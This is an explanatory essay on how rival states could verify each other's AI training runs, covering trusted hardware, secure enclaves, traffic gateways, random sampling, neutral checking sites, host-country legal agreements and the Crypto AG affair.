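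Hardware arrangements that reassure one state tend to alarm the other. State B would like to take the machine home after the check and examine it, but the machine's memory might still contain part of State A's model. State A would prefer a machine it built itself, which State B has no reason to trust. Arms control researchers have faced the same problem with nuclear warheads since the early 1990s.

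### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

If a treaty requires states to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the object in a container really is a warhead. A detector can identify the gamma rays and neutrons that its nuclear material emits, but the full measurement would also reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore add an information barrier, which processes the data inside the device and displays only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that the field uses "certification" for convincing the host that the device leaks nothing and "authentication" for convincing the inspector that the result is genuine.

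The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such measurements from 1996 to 2002. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes the aim as letting the two countries place weapon material under permanent IAEA monitoring while keeping its form classified. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a history from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, the device would have checked three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its mix of isotopes and its mass. One American system for the project used five computers, four to collect detector data and a fifth to combine it.

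The initiative showed that rivals can agree on which facts about a secret object a machine may reveal, but it never put a machine into service. After elections in both countries, the new administrations decided, as Shea recounts, to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Scientists later completed a prototype and demonstrated it in 2009.

Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007, the first to pair a nuclear-armed state with one without nuclear weapons. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in that would reveal no secrets, and their second measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. They built the second around a simple 8-bit chip, using parts anyone can buy, and published the circuit diagrams and software. Two governments can therefore design such a device together, and neither has to accept one whose workings it doesn't know. But publishing the design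 does not prove that the unit used in an inspection was built to it.

Random selection can help guard against doctored hardware. Suppose the two states build ten identical units, and State B picks one by lot for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If State A has doctored one unit, State B has a 1 in 10 chance of using it and a 9 in 10 chance of dismantling it. State A reveals no secrets by giving the nine away, because they have never been exposed to any. State A could also keep a few of the nine and search them for hidden transmitters. All this depends on whether dismantling a unit would reveal the alteration.

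### A detector built on a 1970s processor

Most of the devices that Kütt and Glaser reviewed relied on fairly complex hardware or software, even though their designers had tried to keep them simple. One ran a version of Windows. Kütt and Glaser instead used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers and has 4,237 transistors. It may be the best understood of all processors, because enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its entire circuit and built a working copy out of individual transistors.

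The 6502 chip's age is another reason to trust it. Someone who wanted to sabotage a warhead inspection through one made around 1980 would have had to plan it decades before anyone designed the inspection. The chip is also so slow that it has little spare capacity to run hidden software.

Their prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two additional circuit cards and an ordinary radiation detector. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 bins, and compares the counts with those from a reference warhead, the template:

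χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in bin i, and Tᵢ is the number in the template. A small χ² means the measurement matches the template. A measurement takes two to three minutes, and the spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device on small laboratory sources of sodium-22 and caesium-137, not on weapons. The two cards are new designs, so the states would still have to examine them. By 2019, after about 30 years of research by several countries, no device had satisfied both host and inspector.

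A referee for AI training could check for an exact match, which these warhead detectors cannot do. Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements of the same warhead always differ slightly. The states must therefore negotiate how much mismatch with the template (χ²) to allow, and the device has to store the template, which is itself secret. If State A and State B fix the arithmetic of the training run in advance, the referee only has to check whether its result matches the committed hash, which reveals nothing about the model.

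### How much computer the check needs

Even an Apple IIe could do the smallest version of the one-step check, which computes a single entry in a matrix product. The 16 kilobytes of input fit in its 64 kilobytes of memory. Its 6502 processor can only add and subtract 8-bit numbers, so software must build each multiplication from many small steps. At roughly 5,000 clock cycles per multiplication and addition, the 4,096 products would take about 20 seconds.

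| | One entry of a matrix product | One operator (two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices) | One interval of 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8,192 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^21 |
| Material to load | 16 kilobytes | 67 megabytes | A 1.2-terabyte checkpoint, the data and the code |
| Time on a 6502 | 20 seconds | 11 years | 630 billion years |
| Time on modern hardware | Instant | Seconds on a laptop | 2.3 days on 100 AI chips |

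Experts can still examine many processors that are more powerful than the 6502 but simpler than those in modern laptops. Harack and colleagues note that single-layer chips with large features can be imaged reliably. Even at 100 million operations per second, such a chip could recompute the whole operator in 23 minutes. Two states could probably build a machine they both trusted to run the one-step check.

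State B needs sampled re-execution because it lacks the training data, and the machine that runs it would have to use the same class of chip that trained State A's model. Just storing one checkpoint takes 15 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

### Why nobody can inspect a modern AI chip

NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. They are spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them without destroying the chip. Dismantling a random sample of chips doesn't solve the problem either. Nobody can prove that two such chips are identical, so State B might take apart dozens and learn little about the one that handles State A's files.

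The states could instead have inspectors watch the chips being made. But chip designers such as NVIDIA and manufacturers such as TSMC owe their lead partly to trade secrets, which foreign inspectors on the production line might learn. Harack and colleagues expect intense opposition from the companies and their governments unless someone invents a way to supervise production that protects those secrets.

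An attacker can compromise a chip during design, manufacture or packaging, and a software update cannot remove the flaw later. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examined defences from design through manufacture and found that none is sufficient alone. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips that matter most, and suggests having neutral bodies verify production without publishing what they see.

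Using the AI chip to check itself makes the check harder to secure. Baker and colleagues point out that any improvement in the chip's security may then delay or alter the whole product, which manufacturers have commercial reasons to resist. Even companies that pay outsiders to find flaws in their hardware rarely offer more than $100,000, a trivial sum for a government that wants to exploit one. Baker and colleagues suggest separate verification hardware, which engineers could design for security without slowing down the AI chip.

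### Secure enclaves depend on their makers

Many processors already have a feature that seems to meet both requirements: a secure enclave, which is a protected environment whose contents the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the chip's public key. The chip derives the matching private key from the secret numbers and uses it to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. It also encrypts what the enclave holds in memory. State B could check the signature and compare the hash with that of a program both states had approved. State A would then load its files, and both states would receive only the program's answer.

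In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with safety questions, some from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Both Google's weights and the evaluators' questions stayed confidential. The whole test ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, and the paper puts the extra computation at less than 5%. This is the most practical evidence so far that two organisations can run a joint check on secret files.

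The two sides were not enemies, however. Google could not run the model using only open-source components, so the evaluators accepted some code they could not inspect. Google's own services also verified the signed report about the software. Trask and colleagues hope to remove both weaknesses. They also say that the computer's owner and the chip's manufacturer must not work together, a condition that better software would not remove.

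That assumption is reasonable for an evaluator and a cloud company, but probably not for State A and State B. The pilot relied on chips from NVIDIA and Intel, both American companies. If the United States were State A, China would have to believe that Washington could neither persuade nor force these companies to help it cheat. The United States would have the same doubt about Chinese chips.

State A would also physically possess the computer. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, warns that current enclaves are not secure against physical attacks, and Harack and colleagues add that NVIDIA did not design the H100 generation to withstand sophisticated ones. An enclave could still help as one of several layers, or in a dispute between two countries that both trust the manufacturer.

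### A second processor to watch the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data, and could confirm claims about what the chip had done, such as how many operations it performed for a training run. It could also block a forbidden computation before it happened.

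Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival countries could trust such a device. The countries could adapt an existing security chip, but its designers may have deliberately left a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. The countries could instead design a new device together and make each participant justify every choice, so that a hidden purpose would be hard to disguise.

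If the countries cannot cooperate even that far, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then exploit a secret weakness in its own processor without the other's processor exposing it. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They say an increase in cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, for example, might be acceptable.

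With the lock in place, State B could shut down State A's chips by designing its own processor to give wrong answers. A country that depended on those chips for its economy or defence would hesitate to install a device that gave its rival such power.

Aarne and Petrie also describe how to supervise production. Representatives of each bloc would be present in the factory, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips. Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a doctored batch. Inspectors would examine one device in 1,000 thoroughly. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the chance of finding at least one would be

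1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63%.

That might deter an attacker who needs many doctored chips, for example to hide a large training run. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a powerful model might take only one, which the inspectors would find just 0.1% of the time.

### A gateway with no mutually trusted chip

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design in which each state uses its own equipment to watch the same signals, so the two do not need a chip that both trust. A passive optical splitter makes this possible. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering through one leaves through both. It contains no circuits or software, and Cankaya notes in the working paper on low-trust verification that an inspector can check it with a microscope.

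The gateway would sit on the links between a data centre and the outside world. State B's processor would hash the traffic passing through and send State B only the hashes. A splitter would give State A a copy of everything sent to State B, so State A could recompute the hashes from its own record of the traffic and notice if State B received anything else. State B could later pick any hash and demand that State A submit the matching data to a closed checking facility.

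Traffic can also carry hidden messages in details that ordinary users ignore, such as the exact timing of a signal. The gateway therefore cleans the traffic as it passes, and one state can check each component that the other has to rely on:

| Component | What it does | How a distrustful state checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cleaner | Overwrites the parts of each message that could hide information and releases messages on a fixed schedule | Both states compare its output with the values they agreed on |
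| State B's hash processor | Turns the content of the traffic into hashes | State A recomputes the hashes |
| State A's timing device | Sends the hashes on at regular times, so that their timing carries no message | State B compares what went in with what came out |
| Optical splitters | Give both states the same signal | Either state can take one to a laboratory |

Some of the overwritten values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. But a state that chose them alone could use them to send coded messages, so the two states generate them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each picks a number in secret and sends the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If State A picked 1011 and State B picked 0110, the result is 1101.

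The result is random as long as at least one state chose its number at random. A state that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the refusal would be obvious. The same protocol could choose which training intervals to replay. This would keep State A from predicting the sample and State B from steering it towards the files it most wanted to probe.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for data centres where finished models answer customers' questions. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other. Cankaya's working paper suggests either drawing the gateway's boundary around the whole training cluster or sampling the traffic inside it. State A's declared run occupied about 257 chips, so one boundary would be enough. A frontier run with many thousands of chips would need a much larger guarded area.

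The gateway is meant to stop State A from extracting the results of a secret computation, though it does not directly prevent the computation itself. If State A trained for another 30,000 steps, the new weights would have to leave through the gateway, and State A would later have to explain that traffic.

The largest remaining gap comes from inexact arithmetic. If the checking facility tolerates small differences between a model's original answers and the replayed ones, State A can hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second would leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. These are worst-case figures. Exact reproducibility would close this gap. By comparison, State A could send only about 1,000 bits per day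 by faking hardware failures.

### Duplicate machines in a guarded room

Cankaya proposes examining the secret files behind the hashes the gateway collects on at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by State A, one by State B and one by a third party. The clusters would come from separate supply chains and share as little hardware and software design as possible. Splitters would feed all of them the same files and challenges, and nothing would leave the room unless their answers agreed. To falsify an answer, an attacker would have to compromise all the clusters in the same way.

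State B may not be able to make fast AI chips that it trusts. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into a fast "executor", which may contain ordinary AI chips, and a small, simple "instructor" that the cluster's owner can secure. To replay steps 63,001 to 64,000, for example, State B's instructor gives the executor the checkpoint at step 63,000, the training data and the program. It withholds State A's claimed result so that the executor cannot simply copy it. The executor returns its own checkpoint for step 64,000, and the instructor compares it with State A's.

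This is the most promising way for states that distrust each other to use sampled re-execution, because only the comparison needs a trusted chip. The clusters must produce identical bits, which requires either fixed arithmetic or a record of everything that affected the original rounding, such as the chip model, software version and batch size. Cankaya suggests that a program could then imitate State A's hardware on a different make of chip.

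The checking room would need more protection than the data centre around it. State B can tolerate a small leak from State A's training cluster, because that little data is unlikely to include a useful model. But State A can tolerate almost no leakage from the checking room, where State B's programmable computers handle weights and training data and even a few bits could matter. The room might contain as few as three racks of equipment, though, which would be much easier to guard thoroughly than a data centre.

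Cankaya would keep the room inside State A's facility so the files never leave it. Guards and cameras would record who entered and what they touched, and sensors would monitor for radio or acoustic signals. Either state could remove an optical component at short notice and send it to a laboratory. To make bribery and recruitment harder, State A could require inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

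These precautions replace some trust in chips with trust in guards, locks and inspections. That seems reasonable, since governments have far more experience with guarding rooms than with certifying billions of transistors. But one successful break-in could undermine the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues say their design depends entirely on the gateway being the only way out, and they leave the physical security to others.

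### What 3,200 random checks would catch

The checking room can be small because it examines only a sample. If a fraction p of State A's records is false and each check of a false record exposes it, k random checks will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of records are false (p = 0.001) and 3,200 are checked at random (k = 3,200), the chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3200, or about 4%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 96%. This doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks would be enough even for a trillion. With only a thousand records, one would simply check them all.

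The result depends on how finely State A divides its records. Suppose it committed to a checkpoint after each of its 100,000 steps and falsified 100 steps in a row. Replaying 3,200 random steps would take 100 chips a little over a week and have a 96% chance of exposing this. If State A instead committed to one checkpoint per 1,000 steps, and the false steps all fell in the same interval, replaying five of the 100 intervals would take the same chips about 12 days and have a 5% chance of including the falsified one.

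Finer records also require more storage or computation. State A doesn't know which steps the sample will include, so it must either keep all 100,000 checkpoints, which take up 120 petabytes, or repeat most of its run to recreate the ones it needs.

Whether a 96% chance of detection is enough depends on what a small deception could achieve. If State A made every batch 30% larger, every record would be false and a single check would reveal it. If it added forbidden data to just ten steps, 3,200 checks would have only a 27% chance of finding any of them. The guarantee also weakens as runs get longer, since 0.1% of a ten-million-step run is 10,000 steps. The checks cover only the records State A declared, so the states would still need the gateway or a count of chip-hours to detect anything undeclared.

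### A proof for one operator

A zero-knowledge proof might let the two states do without a shared machine. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it keeps chosen inputs secret. Each state would use its own computers, State A to produce the proof and State B to verify it. Cankaya treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the checking room if they come to require little enough computation. In one experiment the working paper cites, a single AI chip took 803 seconds to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly.

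Arun and colleagues estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, which is too much for a whole training run. At 10,000 times, a proof for a single disputed operator would take 1.4 × 10^15 operations. An AI chip at full capacity could do that in a few seconds, though real proof software would use the chip less efficiently. State A would not have to show anyone the 17 million weights involved.

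The main obstacle is rounding. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they must imitate floating-point arithmetic, and Cankaya describes exactly imitating an AI chip's additions inside a proof as an open problem. CertiSum's method, which avoids rounding during each sum, might make this easier for low-precision formats. It would also help only after a dispute game had found the operator, so State B would still need a way to produce the second set of hashes.

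### What has been built

FlexHEGs are the furthest from being ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that those most useful for verifying treaties were also the least mature. Ansari classes chips that count their own operations, including flexHEG designs, as plausible but without working prototypes, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, with another four years before enough data centres have them. Ansari argues that no device will be completely tamper-proof and that the right goal is hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do.

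The gateway could come sooner because it does not require changes to the AI chips. Its parts exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record and time trading data, and engineers have built traffic cleaners that can handle links of 100 billion bits per second. Nobody has yet combined the parts in the way Cankaya and colleagues propose. They call their design conceptual, and their simulation ran at about 39 million bits per second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

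Running costs also look modest. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year's traffic in a data centre with 100,000 chips would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. The disks to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The checking room with duplicate machines exists only as a working draft. Cankaya lists basic questions it leaves open, including how to install each state's computers securely, how to power them without creating a hidden channel, and how an alarm could reach State B if State A wanted to suppress it. Research groups have tested some related ideas, such as a small processor that checks a larger one's work before releasing its output, but these prototypes did not have to withstand attacks from two opposing governments.

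More organised development has begun. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* planned to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and hopes to support working demonstrations later. Experience with missiles suggests that governments should fund this work before they have a treaty. Harack and colleagues credit the INF Treaty's success partly to equipment that let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet factory without learning too much about them. Engineers had started developing that equipment years before the two leaders signed the treaty.

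## Running the check on neutral territory

The government of the country that hosts the machines checking State A's files can cut off the power, turn staff away at the border or send in soldiers. Cankaya would keep the checking room inside State A's own facility. Harack and colleagues think a neutral country might be one of the best options. Scher and Thiergart also mention a neutral country as a possible location for a data centre that both sides trust to rerun State A's records without leaking them.

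### A building that two rivals inspect

A third state or an international institution would run Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre, and the rivals, State A and State B, would both inspect and monitor it. Normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

The two states would first have to inspect the building to their satisfaction. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a plant against its declared design to rule out hidden rooms. Inspectors at a neutral site would also look for hidden cables and transmitters. The states could save time by taking over an existing building, but Harack and colleagues point out that inspecting every inch of it might use up some of the time saved.

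Inspectors would do most of their work while engineers installed the computers. They would return for repairs, for random checks, or when one state became suspicious. Between visits, cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors would monitor for tampering. Harack and colleagues believe engineers can set these up to detect someone opening a cabinet without picking up what the chips are computing.

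They think construction could begin at once, but acknowledge that nobody has publicly shown how to secure a data centre against the most capable states. Letting two suspicious governments examine everything makes this harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that both sides might need years of joint work before they trust the chips. Putting the chips in a neutral country wouldn't make them more trustworthy, because the location only affects who can get at the building.

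### Six terabytes in, one answer out

Suppose the site reruns five of State A's intervals of 1,000 steps, which takes 100 chips about 12 days. State A has to deliver the five checkpoints where these intervals start, which total 6 terabytes, and 5% of its training data, which is about 66 billion tokens or less than 0.3 terabytes at four bytes per token. Everything fits on a few disks, so the site doesn't need an internet connection. Harack and colleagues describe how such an isolated site could receive files, with the encrypted disks arriving in one delivery and the keys in another.

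Scher and Thiergart say the site would ideally report only whether State A had declared its computation correctly. But some questions need a person, such as whether the wrong numbers at step 63,418 look like a hardware fault. Harack and colleagues suggest human assessors could examine the parts of the records State A agrees to show them. For each judgement, an assessor would send out a single bit, perhaps by raising a flag that both states could see from outside.

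The site can't erase assessors' memories afterwards as it can a computer's, so they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company. In an extreme case they might live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues doubt that this would usually be workable. Their flags would also come without reasons, so State A could not contest the judgement and other governments could not evaluate it. Human assessors are therefore a poor choice for routine disputes, though they might save a treaty that was about to collapse.

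### The right to wipe everything

Harack and colleagues expect that both states might reserve the right to erase or destroy every device with a memory, without asking the other. State A would want this right in case soldiers stormed the building, but it could also use it to stop a check it was about to fail.

Commitments limit the damage. State A still has the files at home, and if it sends them again, the hashes will show whether they are the same. The site can then start over, having lost at most 12 days.

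A new sample would be more dangerous than the delay. State A learns which intervals the site will rerun when it has to deliver the files. If it falsified one of its 100 intervals, a sample of five has a 5% chance of including that interval. Suppose the site drew a new sample after a wipe. State A would wipe the computers whenever the false interval came up, and the site would catch it only if the interval came up twice in a row:

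0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

The treaty should require that the same sample be kept after a wipe, and should count a second or third wipe as a default by the state that ordered it.

### What a third country would add

A state that hosts the site can decide which people and equipment reach it, and can monitor any signals that come out. State B will worry that State A is manipulating the check if State A hosts, and State A will worry about theft if State B does. Holding the check in a third country reduces both fears but does not remove them.

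Harack and colleagues see no reason to think hosting would give a country much diplomatic or military power. That seems right most of the time, but a host could still delay a check for a few weeks while other governments were deciding on sanctions, and one of the rivals might pay well for that. Harack and colleagues suggest several sites in different countries, so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening to close its site.

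Extra sites make the service more reliable, but they could also make it less secret. Suppose there are three sites, each with an independent 10% chance of being unavailable when the states need it. The chance that all three are unavailable is 0.1%. But if each site also has an independent 10% chance of having been penetrated by spies, and State A sends its files to all three, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. It would be safer to use one site and keep the others in reserve.

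State A would probably object most to its files leaving the country. Scher and Thiergart say that if international verification becomes necessary, a government's model weights and code could be as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. Few governments would send such material abroad if they had an alternative.

Harack and colleagues also consider a much larger version, in which the rivals do some of their actual training in neutral data centres. The files would not have to be moved for a check, and a state that left the treaty would lose the chips it had placed there. The two states could increase the share gradually and in step to build confidence. But the host would then control something valuable, so the argument that it gains little power would no longer hold.

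### What the host would have to promise

Without a special agreement, local police and courts would have the same power over the site as over any other building. The OPCW (1997) has such an agreement with the Netherlands, covering its offices, laboratory and equipment store. Estonia signed one with Luxembourg in June 2017 for a "data embassy", a space in a Luxembourg data centre where it keeps government data and information systems. The Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017) contains the text and the Luxembourg government's explanation.

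Luxembourg agreed by treaty to give Estonia's data centre protections similar to an embassy's, while stating that it is not legally an embassy. Estonia could have relied instead on the Vienna Convention of 1961, which protects embassies, but nobody knew whether a court would apply it to servers. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia did not want to be the first to test this.

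| | OPCW and the Netherlands | Estonia and Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Only with the Director-General's permission | Only with the approval of Estonia's representative |
| Files | Archives, including computer data, and samples are inviolable | All stored data count as Estonia's archives and are inviolable |
| Equipment | No search, seizure or expropriation | "immunity from every form of legal process" |
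| Staff | Immunity for official acts; senior officials have diplomatic status | No personal immunities |
| Protection | Police guard the boundary and the vicinity | As good as Luxembourg gives itself |
| Electricity | Same priority as essential government agencies | Premises "in full working condition" |
| Disputes with the host | Three arbitrators | Three arbitrators |
| Closure | Only if both sides agree | Either side can give 24 months' notice |

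The OPCW's agreement gives it unusual freedom from local law. The headquarters are "under the control and authority of the OPCW", and its regulations override conflicting Dutch laws there. If the Dutch government objects to a regulation, the regulation stays in force until arbitrators decide. Similar terms would matter if a local court ordered a checking site to preserve data that State A had the right to wipe.

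Immunity for staff is a harder problem. Under Luxembourg's terms, the police could arrest a technician on the way to work and question them about State A's model. The OPCW's officials are much better protected, and its inspectors may carry equipment and samples in and out of the country. But State A would not want a technician who sold its weights to escape prosecution. The OPCW must waive immunity when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation's interests. A checking site would need a similar rule, and the states would have to agree on which country's courts would hear the case.

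Electricity should be easier. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100 of them need up to 70 kilowatts, plus the power for cooling and other equipment. A site of that size could run on its own generators during a power cut. If the rivals trained their models there, the training would depend on the host's grid.

The closure clause matters most if a rival pressures the host. Luxembourg can end its agreement with Estonia unilaterally, though the 24 months before termination takes effect would be enough for about 60 consecutive 12-day checks. The Dutch government cannot end its agreement with the OPCW without the organisation's consent. That arrangement would suit a referee better, because the host could respond to threats by saying it had no right to close the site.

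### One building, several owners

Both agreements assume that one guest owns or holds everything inside. At a checking site, State A would own the weights, State B would own some of the computers, and other computers might come from a third country.

Suppose the check is over and State B wants its computer back to see whether anyone altered it. On Luxembourg's terms, the machine would be State B's property and no court could seize it. But its memory might still contain part of State A's model, which by the same logic would be State A's inviolable archive. Neither agreement has a rule for this conflict. A new one could give State A the right, before the machine leaves the building, to destroy any memory that has held its files.

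Fire is another weak point because both agreements let the host presume consent to enter in an emergency. Someone who wanted to get in could start a fire or falsely report one. The OPCW's version is narrower, because it applies only if the host cannot reach the Director-General or a representative in time. A checking site could keep a duty officer on call at all hours, train its own firefighters and lock its computers before anyone else came in.

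These agreements also don't restrain other countries. The Dutch government announced in October 2018 that its military intelligence service had caught four Russian officers that April trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside the headquarters. The Netherlands had kept its promise to protect the surroundings. A more neutral country with a weaker intelligence service might have missed the attempt, so State A and State B would have to consider a host's competence as well as its foreign policy.

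### Chips that need an export licence

The Netherlands exempts the OPCW's official imports and exports from Dutch restrictions, but it cannot lift another country's export controls. A neutral site would need advanced AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart note that US law already prevents companies from selling the best ones to many countries. They suggest that the US go further and normally refuse exports to countries that are not close allies, though they acknowledge that this could have significant drawbacks. Such a policy would conflict with their idea of a data centre in a neutral country, because a host independent enough of the US to satisfy China might not be able to buy the chips.

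Buying from a company outside the United States would not necessarily help. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington also controls certain goods made abroad with American technology. If it also limited who may operate American chips abroad, Chinese staff at a neutral site might need an explicit exemption.

Other laws could compromise the site after the chips arrived. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American technology companies control abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The site could reduce this risk by owning its machines outright and giving no supplier remote access, but it would still need repairs and spare parts.

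The rivals could remove most of these obstacles, since they wrote the laws. The AI treaty, which is separate from the host agreement, could require State A and State B to license everything the site needs, including replacements and software updates. Because the site uses only about 100 chips, they could also store a complete spare set in the building from the start. If either state later refused a licence, it would be breaking the treaty, and its refusal would not stop the current check.

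### Crypto AG

Swiss neutrality once helped Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, sell governments encryption devices that were not secure. Swissinfo reports that more than 100 countries bought the company's devices. The main public account of what the Swiss state knew is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an investigation by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

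American intelligence had an understanding with the firm's Swedish owner from the 1950s. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly took over the company together. The company sold many customers devices whose encryption its owners could break. The BND pulled out at the end of 1993.

That autumn Switzerland's foreign intelligence service discovered who owned the company and that it exported weak devices. It did not warn the customers. It collected technical details so that it could read their messages too, and later obtained such details with American consent. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary with extracts, says that only the service's successive heads and at most two other employees knew. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it.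 No defence minister learned the truth until 2019.

GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what Crypto AG did. The cooperation was legal, and Swiss law still allows a foreign intelligence service to use a Swiss company against other countries if the Swiss service takes part. When the story broke, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung wrote that government approval of the operation would be a disaster for the country's neutral self-image, according to Swissinfo. GPDel found that ministers had not known. For State B, that is worse than if they had known, because it means a government can promise neutrality in good faith while a handful of its own officials work with the other side.

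Crypto AG's customers had much less protection than State A and State B would have, because they bought finished devices from a single maker. GPDel believes the company never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect what they bought and even influence the design. This supports Harack and colleagues' insistence that both rivals verify the site themselves. But inspection can fail. Another Swiss manufacturer, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to federal agencies, and the defence ministry discovered this only between 2002 and 2008.

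The affair suggests some terms for a host agreement. The host could make it a crime for its intelligence services to help anyone spy on the site, and give its parliament full access to the services' files. It would also have to forbid the services to destroy those files. Between 2011 and 2014 the Swiss service destroyed correspondence with foreign partners that it should have kept, so GPDel could not be sure that it had seen everything important. State A and State B should each still treat the host as if it were working for the other when they design the site.

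A host can also cause trouble without foreign pressure, as the aftermath of the Crypto AG affair shows. After the Swiss government discussed the affair in December 2019, the economics ministry suspended the general export licences of the company's successors, apparently to avoid bad press. GPDel found no legal justification for the suspension. A checking site that needed to send a broken computer abroad could face a similar problem unless its host had exempted it, as the Netherlands exempts the OPCW.

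### A site in each rival's country

State A and State B could do without a host by building one site each. The location would then determine what a government could gain by seizing the building during a check of State A's run:

| Location | Who could seize the site | What they would gain | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | State A | State B's computers and any secret tests | State A manipulates the check |
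| State B | State B | State A's weights, data and code | State B steals the files |
| Neutral country | The host, perhaps for one of the rivals | Both | The host has secretly taken sides |

The obvious arrangement is to check each state's training runs on its own soil. Each state's files stay in the country, and each government hosts the other's inspectors. If State A harasses State B's inspectors, State B can do the same to State A's. Harack and colleagues observe that one side sometimes has more to fear than the other, for example when a secret military model has to pass a fairly ordinary test. If the model is State A's and the test is State B's, State A risks far more, which is an argument for running the check on State A's soil. If State B's tests are also secret, a neutral site becomes more attractive.

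Paired sites depend on relations between the rivals. If one state expels the other's staff, both sites will probably close, just when a ruling is most needed. A neutral site could stay open, but only if both states still wanted to use it. Russia, for example, called off a meeting of the New START commission even though it was to be held on neutral ground in Cairo.

Harack and colleagues describe a hardware verification facility where engineers from both states examine equipment side by side. If either state tested a computer alone, the other might suspect it of altering the machine. The states could put this facility in a neutral country, seal the approved computers there and send them to a checking room on each rival's soil. The host would see only empty machines, so a spy could tamper with them but would find no weights to steal. Seals, guards and sensors would then have to protect the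 machines from the state that received them. This looks like a better use of neutral territory than sending State A's weights abroad.

### Possible hosts and a British proposal

Luxembourg has experience as a host. Monaco opened a data embassy there in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, and Luxembourg wants to become a centre of digital trust. But the same page describes a data embassy as a way to keep sensitive data in a "friendly country". Luxembourg and Estonia are both NATO members, and Luxembourg promised to meet NATO's standards for physical security. That would reassure Estonia but might not reassure China. Luxembourg has therefore tested the legal arrangements, but not whether two rivals would accept the same host.

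In August 2026, Tom Milton proposed in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AI Security Institute set up a verification team, fund research groups and host joint experiments with other governments and AI companies. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology, and acknowledges his commercial interest. He estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification, and that funders have spent less than £15 million on it. He thinks a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

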